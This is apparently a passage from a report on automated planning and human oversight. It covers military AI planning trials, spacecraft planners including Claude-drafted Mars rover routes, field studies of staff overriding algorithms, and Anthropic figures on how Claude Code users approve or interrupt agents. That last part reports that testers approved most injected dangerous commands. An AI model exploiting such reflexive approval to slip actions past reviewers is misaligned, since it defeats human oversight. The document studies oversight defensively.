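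In May 2026, the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in an exercise called MASH. The first proposed actions, the second matched resources to them and the third added the supporting activities needed for a full plan. If each stage were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, all three would be right about 91% of the time. A captain said his crew completed five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one task used to take, which leaves about ten minutes per task, including any review. Ohlund reported faster decisions but said the data were still being analysed (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026).

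The official account of the DASH exercise that followed, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no viability or accuracy figures. Ohlund said crews now face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to a commander's work, but they make the percentage of viable plans less informative.

### When Marine Corps students used a language model

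The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of student officers a language-model tool during four of its five planning exercises in 2024–2025. A faculty member and a graduate described the results in War on the Rocks, using student survey answers and the vendor's records of how often the students used the tool. This evidence can show when the officers chose to use the tool, but not whether their plans improved.

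Students used the AI system most at the start of planning, especially for mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits and assumptions before proposing courses of action. They also used it more when working outside their own specialism. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students had roles that matched their training, and they often found the output redundant.

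Many students were enthusiastic at first but became frustrated when they couldn't get useful results. They also tended to ask one another instead of the software. The few who kept using it in later stages reported better answers, but they may have persisted because it was already working well for them.

An officer has good reason to seek help with an unfamiliar subject, but is also less able to spot mistakes in the answer, especially omissions. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested 20 language models on mission analysis in 2026, the best satisfied 62% of the requirements. Across the models in the main comparison, the answers included 58% of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions. The students had used older software and could ask it follow-up questions, so these rates don't apply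 directly to their exercises. Before the artillery officer reads the model's analysis, a supply specialist could still reduce the risk by listing the points it must cover.

### The Army's COA-GPT trial

COA-GPT is an experimental Army system that uses a language model to draft courses of action. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes an early version that received extracts from military doctrine along with text and images about the mission. The commander could review a draft and ask for changes. The paper compares the system with an expert human and with programs trained by trial and error, using a version of the game StarCraft II adapted for military research. A game can show how a plan fares against an opponent, but its rules leave out much of what a real staff has to coordinate.

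The Army took a newer version to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders could sketch their intentions on a shared map, which might prevent some of the misunderstandings that arise when software translates a typed request. The aim, according to the announcement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The announcement includes no measurements of speed, plan quality or errors caught by soldiers, so the trial doesn't yet show whether the system works better than an ordinary staff.

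### Smaller staffs and the loss of expertise

If software can draft plans in seconds, a headquarters may need fewer people. The War on the Rocks article that discusses DASH-3 argues for cutting the work of collecting data and assembling briefings, while keeping the officers who coordinate the results and are accountable for them. A smaller headquarters would be easier to move and would give off fewer radio signals for an enemy to detect. The article also proposes concentrating experienced officers where they can challenge the software's assumptions.

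The same article warns against cutting staff too far. Officers may trust a polished plan that they didn't build and can't easily check, which is a form of automation bias. An enemy could exploit that trust by feeding the system false signals. Staff who look unnecessary on a normal day can take over when a colleague is lost or a network fails. Staff who no longer practise planning by hand may be unable to do it when they have to.

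If junior officers learn to judge plans partly by drafting them, a headquarters that automates drafting may have fewer people ten years later who can find mistakes in the software's plans. The exercises were too short to test this. Regular planning sessions without the software would give officers some practice, but would take up part of the time the software saves.

The article recommends testing a smaller staff at one headquarters before changing others. If the trial measured only speed on ordinary days, it would favour the smallest staff. The trial would also need to include days when the network is down, a section chief is absent or some reports are false, and outside planners would need to score the results without knowing which staff produced them.

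## Records from space missions that execute generated plans

The Air Force exercises scored plans for simulated problems, whereas a space mission carries out its plan on a real machine and records what happens. The machine has little power and memory, can contact Earth only at certain times, and is too far away for anyone to steer. In December 2025, a signal between Mars and Earth took about 20 minutes to arrive. If a rover's wheels had started to sink then, staff would have learned of it about 20 minutes later, and an order to stop would have taken another 20 minutes to reach the rover.

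On a space mission, a plan has to work for hours without help, or onboard software has to be able to change it. Engineers can't inspect the spacecraft afterwards, so they design it to send back detailed reports. Most published accounts come from the teams that built the planners and wanted other missions to adopt them, but these teams also described their failures in detail.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

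In May 1999, NASA put a program called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Ground staff normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours and photographing asteroids for navigation. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) describes the program's three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a plan with flexible timing. An executive broke the plan into commands and sent them. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared those commands with sensor readings to identify failures, and suggested recoveries. If the executive could neither carry out nor repair the plan, it was supposed to put the spacecraft in a safe state and request a new one.

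The team had prepared a six-day experiment, but in March 1999 the mission's managers imposed new limits on the camera and the engine, and the team compressed the experiment to two days. This removed the slack between activities. The planner had to undo earlier choices more often, and it sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan.

Earlier tests had missed these cases. The tests covered every pair of settings, but one failure depended on three values at once. The engineers had also assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when some turns took over an hour. They identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at and around them, which revealed two more bugs. They calculated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days, and prepared a procedure in case that happened.

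### The engine that stayed on

The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Staff soon noticed from a simple graph that the planner was searching differently than it had in ground tests. The cause was a file of asteroid targets that differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. When the team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, the planner made a new plan that left the camera on.

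At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, staff realised that Remote Agent hadn't ordered the expected engine shutdown. The plan had stalled, although the program was still running and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. A monitor that checked only whether the program was running would have missed the failure. The team had prepared a list of the actions Remote Agent should take and when, which makes a missing command easier to notice. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to gather more information, then stopped the experiment.

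By late afternoon they had traced the problem to an error in how two parts of the executive's software exchanged messages. A similar mix-up could happen at the medicine depot. A loader checks the order tray, finds it empty and walks to the break room to wait for a bell. While the loader is in the corridor, a clerk drops in an order and rings. The loader misses the bell and keeps waiting for it, while the clerk waits for the loader.

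One part of the program checked for a new message and then began to wait for one. If a message arrived between the check and the wait, that part missed it, and it and another part waited for each other indefinitely. The remedy is to make the check and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt. A plan checker wouldn't have helped, because the plan correctly included the shutdown.

*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, credits Remote Agent with supplying the clues to its own fault. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), a fuller project report, describes the engineers' part more clearly. They could tell at once from the spacecraft's messages that execution had stopped and that the program hadn't abandoned the plan. However, one display showed the plan's progress incorrectly because its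 designers hadn't allowed for missing messages.

### Why thousands of tests missed the fault

According to JPL's release, the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. If those runs had been a fair sample of flight conditions, they would suggest a failure rate below about one in 1,000. But the order in which parts of a program run depends on the computer and what else it is doing, so the ground tests may hardly ever have produced the timing that triggered the bug.

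The team could also run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems. It tested most unusual situations on cheaper simulators and used the best equipment mainly for normal ones. This was a sensible way to test how the planner responded to a broken camera, but it was less suited to finding rare timing errors.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes a 1997 check of one part of the executive using a model checker, a program that examines every order in which the parts of a simplified program can run. The check found five errors, including one with the same pattern as the later failure in flight. The code that failed was written after this check, and nobody checked it this way at the time.

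After the failure, Havelund and colleagues asked for the source code without being told where the fault was. They received it on a Friday and demonstrated the fault by Sunday morning. The test was only partly blind, because they knew that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive, and they recognised the pattern from their earlier work in 1997. In that work, turning about 3,000 lines of code into a form that the model checker could use had taken 12 person-weeks. Searching new code for the pattern that had already caused trouble would have been less work as a precaution.

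### Finishing the experiment with the fault still there

The team had met about 70% of its objectives when it stopped. In about ten hours overnight, it wrote and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives, along with a correction for the fault. The mission's managers accepted the new experiment but refused to send the correction because they thought it had not been tested enough.

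This decision was consistent with how the team had treated late changes all year. From January 1999, a board had to approve every correction, because each one altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The team often preferred to leave a known bug in place and avoid the situation that triggered it.

The engineers thought the fault was very unlikely to recur in six hours, partly because it had never appeared on the ground. This was weak reassurance, since the same ground tests had not revealed the fault before it first occurred. A better safeguard was their tested procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives even if the fault recurred.

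The earlier problem didn't recur on Friday 21 May, but a message about the engine's state was lost. Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence, and its estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues say that sending such messages repeatedly would have avoided this problem, but they never found out why the message was lost.

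NASA reported that the experiment met 100% of its objectives. These were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure, so the figure doesn't measure reliability. In about 35 hours, Remote Agent dealt with all four failures the team simulated: the stuck camera switch, an unresponsive electronics unit, a faulty sensor and a stuck thruster. It also had two unplanned faults, each in the software or its connections. Its planning model covered the camera, engine and other equipment, but didn't cover its own programs waiting for each other.

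### Building a day on Mars with MAPGEN

Remote Agent made its plans on board, without anyone approving each one. For the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004, NASA used a planner called MAPGEN on Earth and kept people closely involved. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, reports that ground staff had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on goals, make a plan for the next Martian day and turn it into commands. Scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that no energy or time would go to waste.

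The tactical activity planner, a member of staff, then built the plan with MAPGEN. The software enforced fixed rules, such as never moving the arm while driving, and timing requirements, such as keeping three pictures of the atmosphere at least 30 minutes apart. It represented the possible times as a simple temporal network. When the user dragged an activity to a new time, the software kept it within its permitted window and moved other activities to fit. It tried to change as little of the existing plan as possible.

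MAPGEN could plan the whole day automatically, and these plans included close to the maximum number of observations. Staff rarely used this function because they had to explain and defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and engineers, and a plan the software had built all at once was hard to explain. They preferred to add a few observations at a time so that they understood each change.

Staff also had to weigh factors that MAPGEN couldn't represent. A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but couldn't ask for it to be as close to noon as possible. Staff had to consider such preferences themselves, as well as which observations they could drop with the least loss and how hard the plan would be to turn into commands. One workaround was to tighten or loosen the fixed limits and try again, but this took too long.

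When MAPGEN rejected an activity, it could list the conflicting constraints, but the list sometimes had hundreds of items. Only the developers used the list while building plans. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to cut typical lists to a tenth of their length, which could still leave dozens of items for someone short of time. Staff also wanted to know what they would have to give up to drive the rover further, which Sarwar's contrastive explanations are designed to show.

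Bresina and colleagues don't measure how much time MAPGEN saved or how many extra observations it made possible. According to a later JPL presentation, staff used it for most of the mission, which is indirect evidence that they found it useful. The staff's habits also show a drawback of human approval, which is that a team may choose a plan with fewer observations because its members can explain it.

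### Planning on board to save energy and money

Staff on Earth have to predict how long each of the rover's activities will take on Mars. JPL engineers explain that staff usually overestimate and then add a margin, which leaves the rover idle. For example, if staff reserve 80 minutes for a drive that takes 45, the rover could sit awake for 35 minutes, using energy that could have gone to another observation. An onboard planner can start the next activity early or let the rover sleep.

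NASA was slow to hand over control to planning software. In 2007, engineers proposed adding a scheduler called CASPER to the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, along with software that chose what to photograph. NASA approved only the photography software. CASPER was already running on Earth Observing-1, a satellite whose software could look for events such as floods in its images and plan further observations.

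Steve Chien of JPL, who helped develop the software, told Space.com that the satellite's running costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million a year after it began using the software (*Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*). Other changes could have contributed to the fall, though a 56% cut is large. Chien thought the saving had probably helped the mission win an extension to October 2007. The yearly figures don't show how long it took to recover the cost of development.

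Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021, began using its onboard planner on 5 October 2023. Staff still decide what they want done. According to a presentation by JPL (2022), they mark activities as mandatory or optional, specify which depend on others, and can let the rover extend an activity or choose between versions of it. The rover sets the times and also schedules its own heating and sleep. According to JPL (2025), it makes a new schedule when it wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected.

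Like the rover scheduler that Agrawal, Chi and colleagues describe, the planner can't undo earlier choices within a run, so it can leave out an observation that would have fitted if it had considered the activities in a different order. On some days, staff need to know that order to predict what the rover will do.

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* says that the planner could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete certain science campaigns in 25% fewer days. These are forecasts from before the planner was in use. *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) says that the rover can adjust to unexpected temperatures or battery performance without waiting for instructions from Earth, a benefit that is harder to measure.

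### Routes drafted by Claude

Perseverance's onboard planner decides when to drive, but people on Earth have traditionally chosen the route. They mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover drives from one to the next. A bad route can end a rover's travels, as when Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had drafted. It drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). That release and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* give the main steps:

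1. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and guidance from their years of driving the rover.
2. Claude examined pictures taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, looking for hazards such as boulders and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the route as commands in the rover's own programming language.
5. The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves.

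The engineers made minor changes. At one point, the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL's release says that Claude used the same images and data as human planners and created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's account suggests it is more accurate to say that Claude drafted the route and people corrected it.

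The number of variables in the simulation doesn't show how many kinds of mistake it could catch. JPL describes the simulation as a check that the commands would work with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it also predicted the rover's position and hazards along the way. In either case, it would presumably miss a rock that was absent from the simulated terrain.

The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, gave it some protection against such rocks. AutoNav steers around obstacles between waypoints, but it can't see far enough to plan a long route. In 2023, Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The direct route was 520 metres, but the rover drove 759, largely because AutoNav steered around rocks that were not visible from orbit, Energy Daily reports.

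Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that JPL's engineers estimate Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. JPL's release doesn't include this estimate, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it covers the time spent preparing the data and checking the result. The two successful drives show that a language model can contribute useful drafts when other software and experienced people check them, but two drives are too few to establish how often Claude's routes contain dangerous errors.

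### How the layers of checking differed

| System | Checks before execution | Protection during execution |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Ground tests and engineers' review of normal command sequences | Fault diagnosis, new plans and an off switch |
| MAPGEN | Rules in the planner, an approval meeting and validation of the final commands | Limited obstacle avoidance on the rover |
| Perseverance's onboard planner | Staff choose the activities and mark those that are mandatory | New schedules when activities fail or their timing changes |
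| Claude's routes | Claude's own revisions, a simulation and engineers' review | AutoNav between waypoints |

Several checks are much safer than one if they miss different things. If three independent checks each missed 10% of faults, only one fault in 1,000 would get past all of them. But if all three relied on the same picture from orbit, a rock missing from that picture could get past them all. The rover drivers improved Claude's route because they had ground-level pictures that Claude lacked, whereas the reviewers in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' planning test had no extra information.

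Remote Agent's off switch was also separate from the planner. A single command from the ground, or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection, could shut the whole program down, even if no one knew what had gone wrong. Bernard and colleagues found that the spacecraft team was less comfortable with the planner than with any other part of Remote Agent, and the ease of regaining control helped persuade the mission's managers to allow the experiment.

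### What other organisations can copy

Deep Space 1 could keep flying safely with its engine on while engineers spent hours looking for a fault. A hospital ward can't stop caring for patients while someone repairs the roster software, so it needs a fallback such as a printed roster. Someone has to keep that roster up to date, or it may list shifts for people who have left.

The missions also had far more expertise for each plan than a home-care manager has. Remote Agent cost about $8 million to develop, and specialists watched it around the clock. The tactical activity planner prepared one plan for one rover's day and defended it to scientists and engineers. A home-care manager with 50 rounds to approve could discuss only the few that have urgent injections and little slack in a similar way.

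Few organisations have anything like JPL's simulated rover. The medicine depot could get part of the benefit by giving the planner last month's orders and comparing its plans with what happened. The comparison might show that the planner assumes 30 minutes for loads that usually take 40. It would be less useful for predicting what people would do under a different plan. While a rover's route doesn't move the rocks on Mars, a new timetable may lead drivers to swap shifts and clinics to change their orders.

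Other precautions are easier. A depot could list the events it expects each morning, so that staff notice when a van hasn't left. Deep Space 1's team held two rehearsals before the flight, and a dispatcher could practise switching the planner off and running a morning by hand. The depot could also refuse untested software changes just before a busy day, provided it can work around known faults.

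## Field studies of staff who override or approve automated decisions

A van driver can leave the route a computer planned, and a shop manager can rewrite a computer-made roster. Many companies record these overrides and what happened afterwards. The records cover people doing their own jobs, where often nobody knows which suggestions are poor until later, if at all. In laboratory studies, such as the one in which pilots reviewed the route between two storms, the researchers know which suggestion is poor.

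### Why the records can mislead

Suppose the medicine depot's dispatcher accepts the software's plan on 80 ordinary days, when deliveries average five minutes late. On 20 days with roadworks, the software's plan would make them 40 minutes late, but the dispatcher changes it and cuts the delay to 25. The average delay is then 25 minutes on days with an override and five on days without. A manager who compared these averages would conclude that overriding adds 20 minutes, when it saves 15.

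Staff choose which automated decisions to override, and they tend to choose unusual cases. This selection can make overrides look worse than they were. It can also make them look better, for example if a dispatcher changed plans only on quiet days, when there was time to adjust them.

The depot could measure the overrides' true effect by randomly choosing which ones to apply. It would follow the dispatcher on about ten of the 20 days and the software on the others, and roadworks would be similar on average in both groups. Ten days is a small sample, though, and few depots would want to ignore a warning about an insulin delivery for the sake of an experiment. Sometimes a similar comparison arises by accident, for instance if a software fault blocks overrides in a few random shops for a month.

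Retailers can experiment more easily because they make many small decisions. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set the prices of most products, and managers can override those prices. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there to measure how the managers' interventions affected commercial results.

### Merchants who kept slow-selling products

A car-parts retailer gave its buyers a tool that flags underperforming products for removal, to free shelf space. The tool forecasts demand for each item in each store from data such as local car registries, the weather and product histories, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The buyers rejected more than half of its choices and kept the products. The company wanted to know whether they did so out of pride or because they knew something the tool didn't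 take into account.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha set up an experiment in which the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and the tool's choices in others. The same flagged product could therefore stay on sale in one store and be removed from another, so the researchers did not have to compare products that buyers wanted to keep with products they were willing to drop.

Kesavan and Kushwaha report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that buyers' overrides of automated decisions reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products.

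A plausible reason is that growing products have shorter sales histories. If a part fits a car model that has only just become popular, the tool has little sales data to use, while a buyer may have heard from suppliers or garages that demand is rising. The buyer has less to add when a part has sold for 15 years. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at a large retailer, where managers could improve on the model's forecasts when it had limited historical data or when conditions were very uncertain.

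Removing the buyers' veto would have raised average profitability but lost what they contributed on growing products. The retailer could instead let buyers override the tool only for those products. It would need to test that rule separately, because buyers would then have a reason to classify old products they wanted to keep as growing.

### Packing instructions that anticipate changes

Software in Alibaba's warehouses tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall.

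Some packers found a better solution because they had information that the software lacked. A packer can see, for example, that a padded coat won't squash into the space the software has allowed for it. Sun and colleagues call such cases information deviations. They call it a complexity deviation when the packer couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items would fit the small box in only one arrangement. An organisation needs to tell the two apart because it can fix missing information by correcting the planning model, but it needs to simplify a plan that is correct but too fiddly.

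Sun and colleagues' program predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new program or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Olin Business School reports that the program could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

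The 4.5% fall in packing time applies only to the targeted packages. If they made up a tenth of all packages (a hypothetical figure), packing time across the warehouse would fall by about 0.45%, which can still be worthwhile at Alibaba's scale. The fall in overrides is less informative than the fall in packing time, because a program could stop packers from switching to larger boxes by prescribing the largest box for everything, which would waste cardboard and van space.

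The experiment randomised the instructions but not whether an override took effect, so it can't show how many of the packers' changes were mistakes. But it shows that a planner can save time by taking account of what people will probably do. If nurses at the home-care agency always swap two visits because of the school run, the planner could schedule those visits in the nurses' order from the start.

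### Managers who edit shift schedules

Roster overrides are harder to evaluate because the manager who edits the roster also runs the shop. A shop may do well after an override because the new roster is better, or because managers who edit rosters carefully also do other things well.

Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo (working paper, 2022 and 2024 versions) studied five years of records from a grocery retailer with more than 500 stores, where an AI tool forecasts demand and schedules staff. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) describes the study as examining how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding the tool. This suggests that shift scheduling offers more room for useful overrides than the stocking of mature car parts. But the records are weaker evidence than an experiment, because managers chose when to override the tool.

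A store manager may know how staff will react to a roster. Another chapter of Kwon's thesis, written with Raman, studies how inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often. A tool that matches staff to hourly demand may produce a roster that looks efficient but keeps changing someone's shifts. If a manager gives that person the same hours each week, the roster may match the forecast less closely, but the person may be more likely to turn up.

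Amazon warehouse managers have repeatedly overridden a new staffing tool, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which summarises a Business Insider report. The managers didn't trust the tool's recommendations, particularly when these seemed to leave their own area understaffed. According to *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a Shopifreaks newsletter item on the same report, managers said, for example, that the tool recommended staffing cuts after a brief dip in package volume and took workers away from urgent areas.

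These are second-hand accounts of complaints, and they include no measurements of whether the overrides helped. A manager could make the same override because they know the dip will end in ten minutes, which is information worth adding, or because they simply want to keep spare staff, which may protect one area's figures but make the building as a whole perform worse. Enforcing the tool's recommendations everywhere would stop both kinds of override.

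Managers' local knowledge can also be prejudice. One Amazon manager asked whether the tool took into account that a tall, heavy man would be better at a certain physical task than a small 67-year-old woman. Staffing by age and build could amount to discrimination, even though the manager's comparison may be true of two particular people. A planner that allocated tasks by personal traits would also fall within one of the EU AI Act's high-risk categories.

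### Drivers who leave the planned route

Delivery drivers override automated decisions more often than almost anyone else in these studies. Li and Phillips analysed a year of deliveries by a large soft drinks company in Mexico and the United States. Three out of four deliveries didn't follow the planned sequence, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*.

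The customers' postcodes were very useful for predicting when drivers would deviate from the planned route. The planner may have lacked information about those neighbourhoods, such as which streets were narrow or which shops accepted deliveries only before ten. Or the drivers there may just have been following habit, since surveys suggest that drivers tend to repeat familiar routes. Asking the drivers would help to separate these explanations, and a shop's delivery hours could then go into the planning model. Drivers with more customers to visit were more likely to deviate and lengthen the route, so Li and Phillips advised the company to concentrate on those routes.

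Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, examined 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They didn't know which navigation tools the couriers had, so they calculated a recommended route themselves. They predicted travel times for each hour and day of the week, and recalculated the fastest route through the remaining addresses after each stop. The study therefore measures how far couriers strayed from a calculated route they may never have seen.

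The couriers chose the calculated next stop much more often than other options, but the distance to a stop influenced them even more. They preferred nearby stops, especially in rush hour and when they had many packages left. This can lengthen a route. For example, a courier on a straight road might have one stop 2 km to the west and two to the east, at 1 km and 6 km. Always going to the nearest remaining stop means driving 1 km east, 3 km back west and then 8 km east, a total of 12 km. Starting with the western stop takes 10 km, although the first drive is twice as long.

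When couriers deviated, the predicted travel time of their routes was on average 91% longer than the optimum (median 54%). The increase was larger for inexperienced couriers and on long routes.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The algorithm picks the route with the lowest predicted time, which favours routes whose times it has underestimated, so its prediction tends to be too low. Actual travel times also exceeded the predictions, by 98% on average and 51% at the median. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that the couriers had no better information about traffic than the algorithm. It could also mean that the predictions leave out delays that would affect any route, such as looking for parking, in which case the calculated route would also have taken longer than predicted.

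Delivery companies also care about more than travel time. Experienced drivers may avoid streets near schools in the morning or visit offices when someone is there to sign. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of packages need another delivery attempt, for reasons including wrong addresses and damage. A route that takes ten minutes longer but avoids two repeat visits may save time over the week. The Shanghai figures are good evidence that couriers favour short hops, but weaker evidence that the company would have gained by making them follow the calculated route.

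### Whose objective, and what feedback

Some overrides look like errors only because the person has aims that the planner wasn't built to serve. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, evaluated two algorithms in a pilot at an inspections department. Both predicted substantially better than the inspectors, but decisions didn't improve, because inspectors used their authority to override the recommendations, partly to serve other aims of the organisation. If a department wants, say, to visit every district regularly as well as find the most violations, it has to put both aims into the software or accept that inspectors will balance them themselves.

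Staff may also change a system's output to serve a competing aim that the organisation would reject. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that managers' changes could make performance worse when the managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had misaligned incentives. A sales manager who gets a bonus for never running out of stock has a reason to raise every forecast, regardless of her local knowledge.

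Other overrides seem to come from habit or a wish to make the work easier. In a field experiment on automatic stock ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers constantly put off orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also describe research on radiologists who were supposed to read scans in a set order but did quick tasks first and grouped similar ones, which lowered their productivity. More experienced doctors deviated more but were still more productive, so the staff who override most aren't necessarily the weakest.

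Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara who could reject a computer's recommended sale prices. When the managers received easier-to-interpret feedback on their revenue, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more, IESE Business School reports. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, found that workers in a vending-machine business were more willing to follow advice on which drinks to stock once the algorithm included their own forecasts.

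Following automated advice more often doesn't always improve results. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's review, the vending-machine workers who ignored the advice did no worse. People should follow a planning system more as it improves, and some evidence suggests they do. Walton College of Business' *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that users adjust forecasts less as the algorithm improves. But they also react more strongly to poor performance from an AI system than from a traditional model, so they could rely on a good system much less after one bad week.

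Companies also keep overrides as protection against rare, extreme errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that put a $23 million price on a textbook and sold thousands of products for a penny, errors that any shop assistant would have noticed. An experiment that lasts a few weeks may include no such error, so it can show that overrides lose money on ordinary days but not how much they save when an extreme error occurs. A company could reduce routine overrides and keep this protection by having people review only plans that fall outside normal limits.

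### How often people approve and interrupt AI agents

Users of AI agents may approve dozens of small actions in an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default at that time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

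Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

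Checking less and interrupting more is a reasonable way to supervise software, where people can test the result and often undo a mistake. But experienced users may do this because they give the agent harder tasks, a more worrying explanation that also fits the figures and that Anthropic acknowledges is possible. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

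The comparison also has a selection problem. The approval figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, so an ordinary user's habits might not change in the same way.

The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, which is roughly what an information deviation does in a warehouse. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions did not involve a fault, such as when users had enough help to continue alone (7%) or changed their requirements (5%). An organisation that counted every interruption as a caught error would therefore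 overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that its customers had built. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the records, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For privacy reasons, staff couldn't check its classifications against the records.

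Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an individual action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a complete plan than with a stream of small requests. Approval and rejection rates alone do not show whether people can tell good proposals from bad ones.

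Anthropic had a research firm test whether 1,053 paid software testers would notice a dangerous request. At one point in each session, the firm replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approval becomes a reflex. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would, so real users may do better.

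Anthropic was measuring its own product in both publications and had an interest in the results. In the February study, it argues against rules requiring people to approve every action. In the August article, it defends the decision to replace most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

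## Inquiries into failed plans in public services and airlines

Unlike a field experiment, which compares many decisions, an inquiry starts from one failure and works backwards. Investigators can collect messages, contracts, vehicle records and interviews, and establish the order of events. They can often show that one event contributed to another, for example that a dispatcher sent a distant ambulance because the screen showed the nearest one in the wrong street. But they can't estimate how often such software fails, because nobody holds inquiries into plans that work. If managers ignored staff warnings before nine in ten failed launches, and also before nine in ten successful ones, an ignored warning would not help predict failure.

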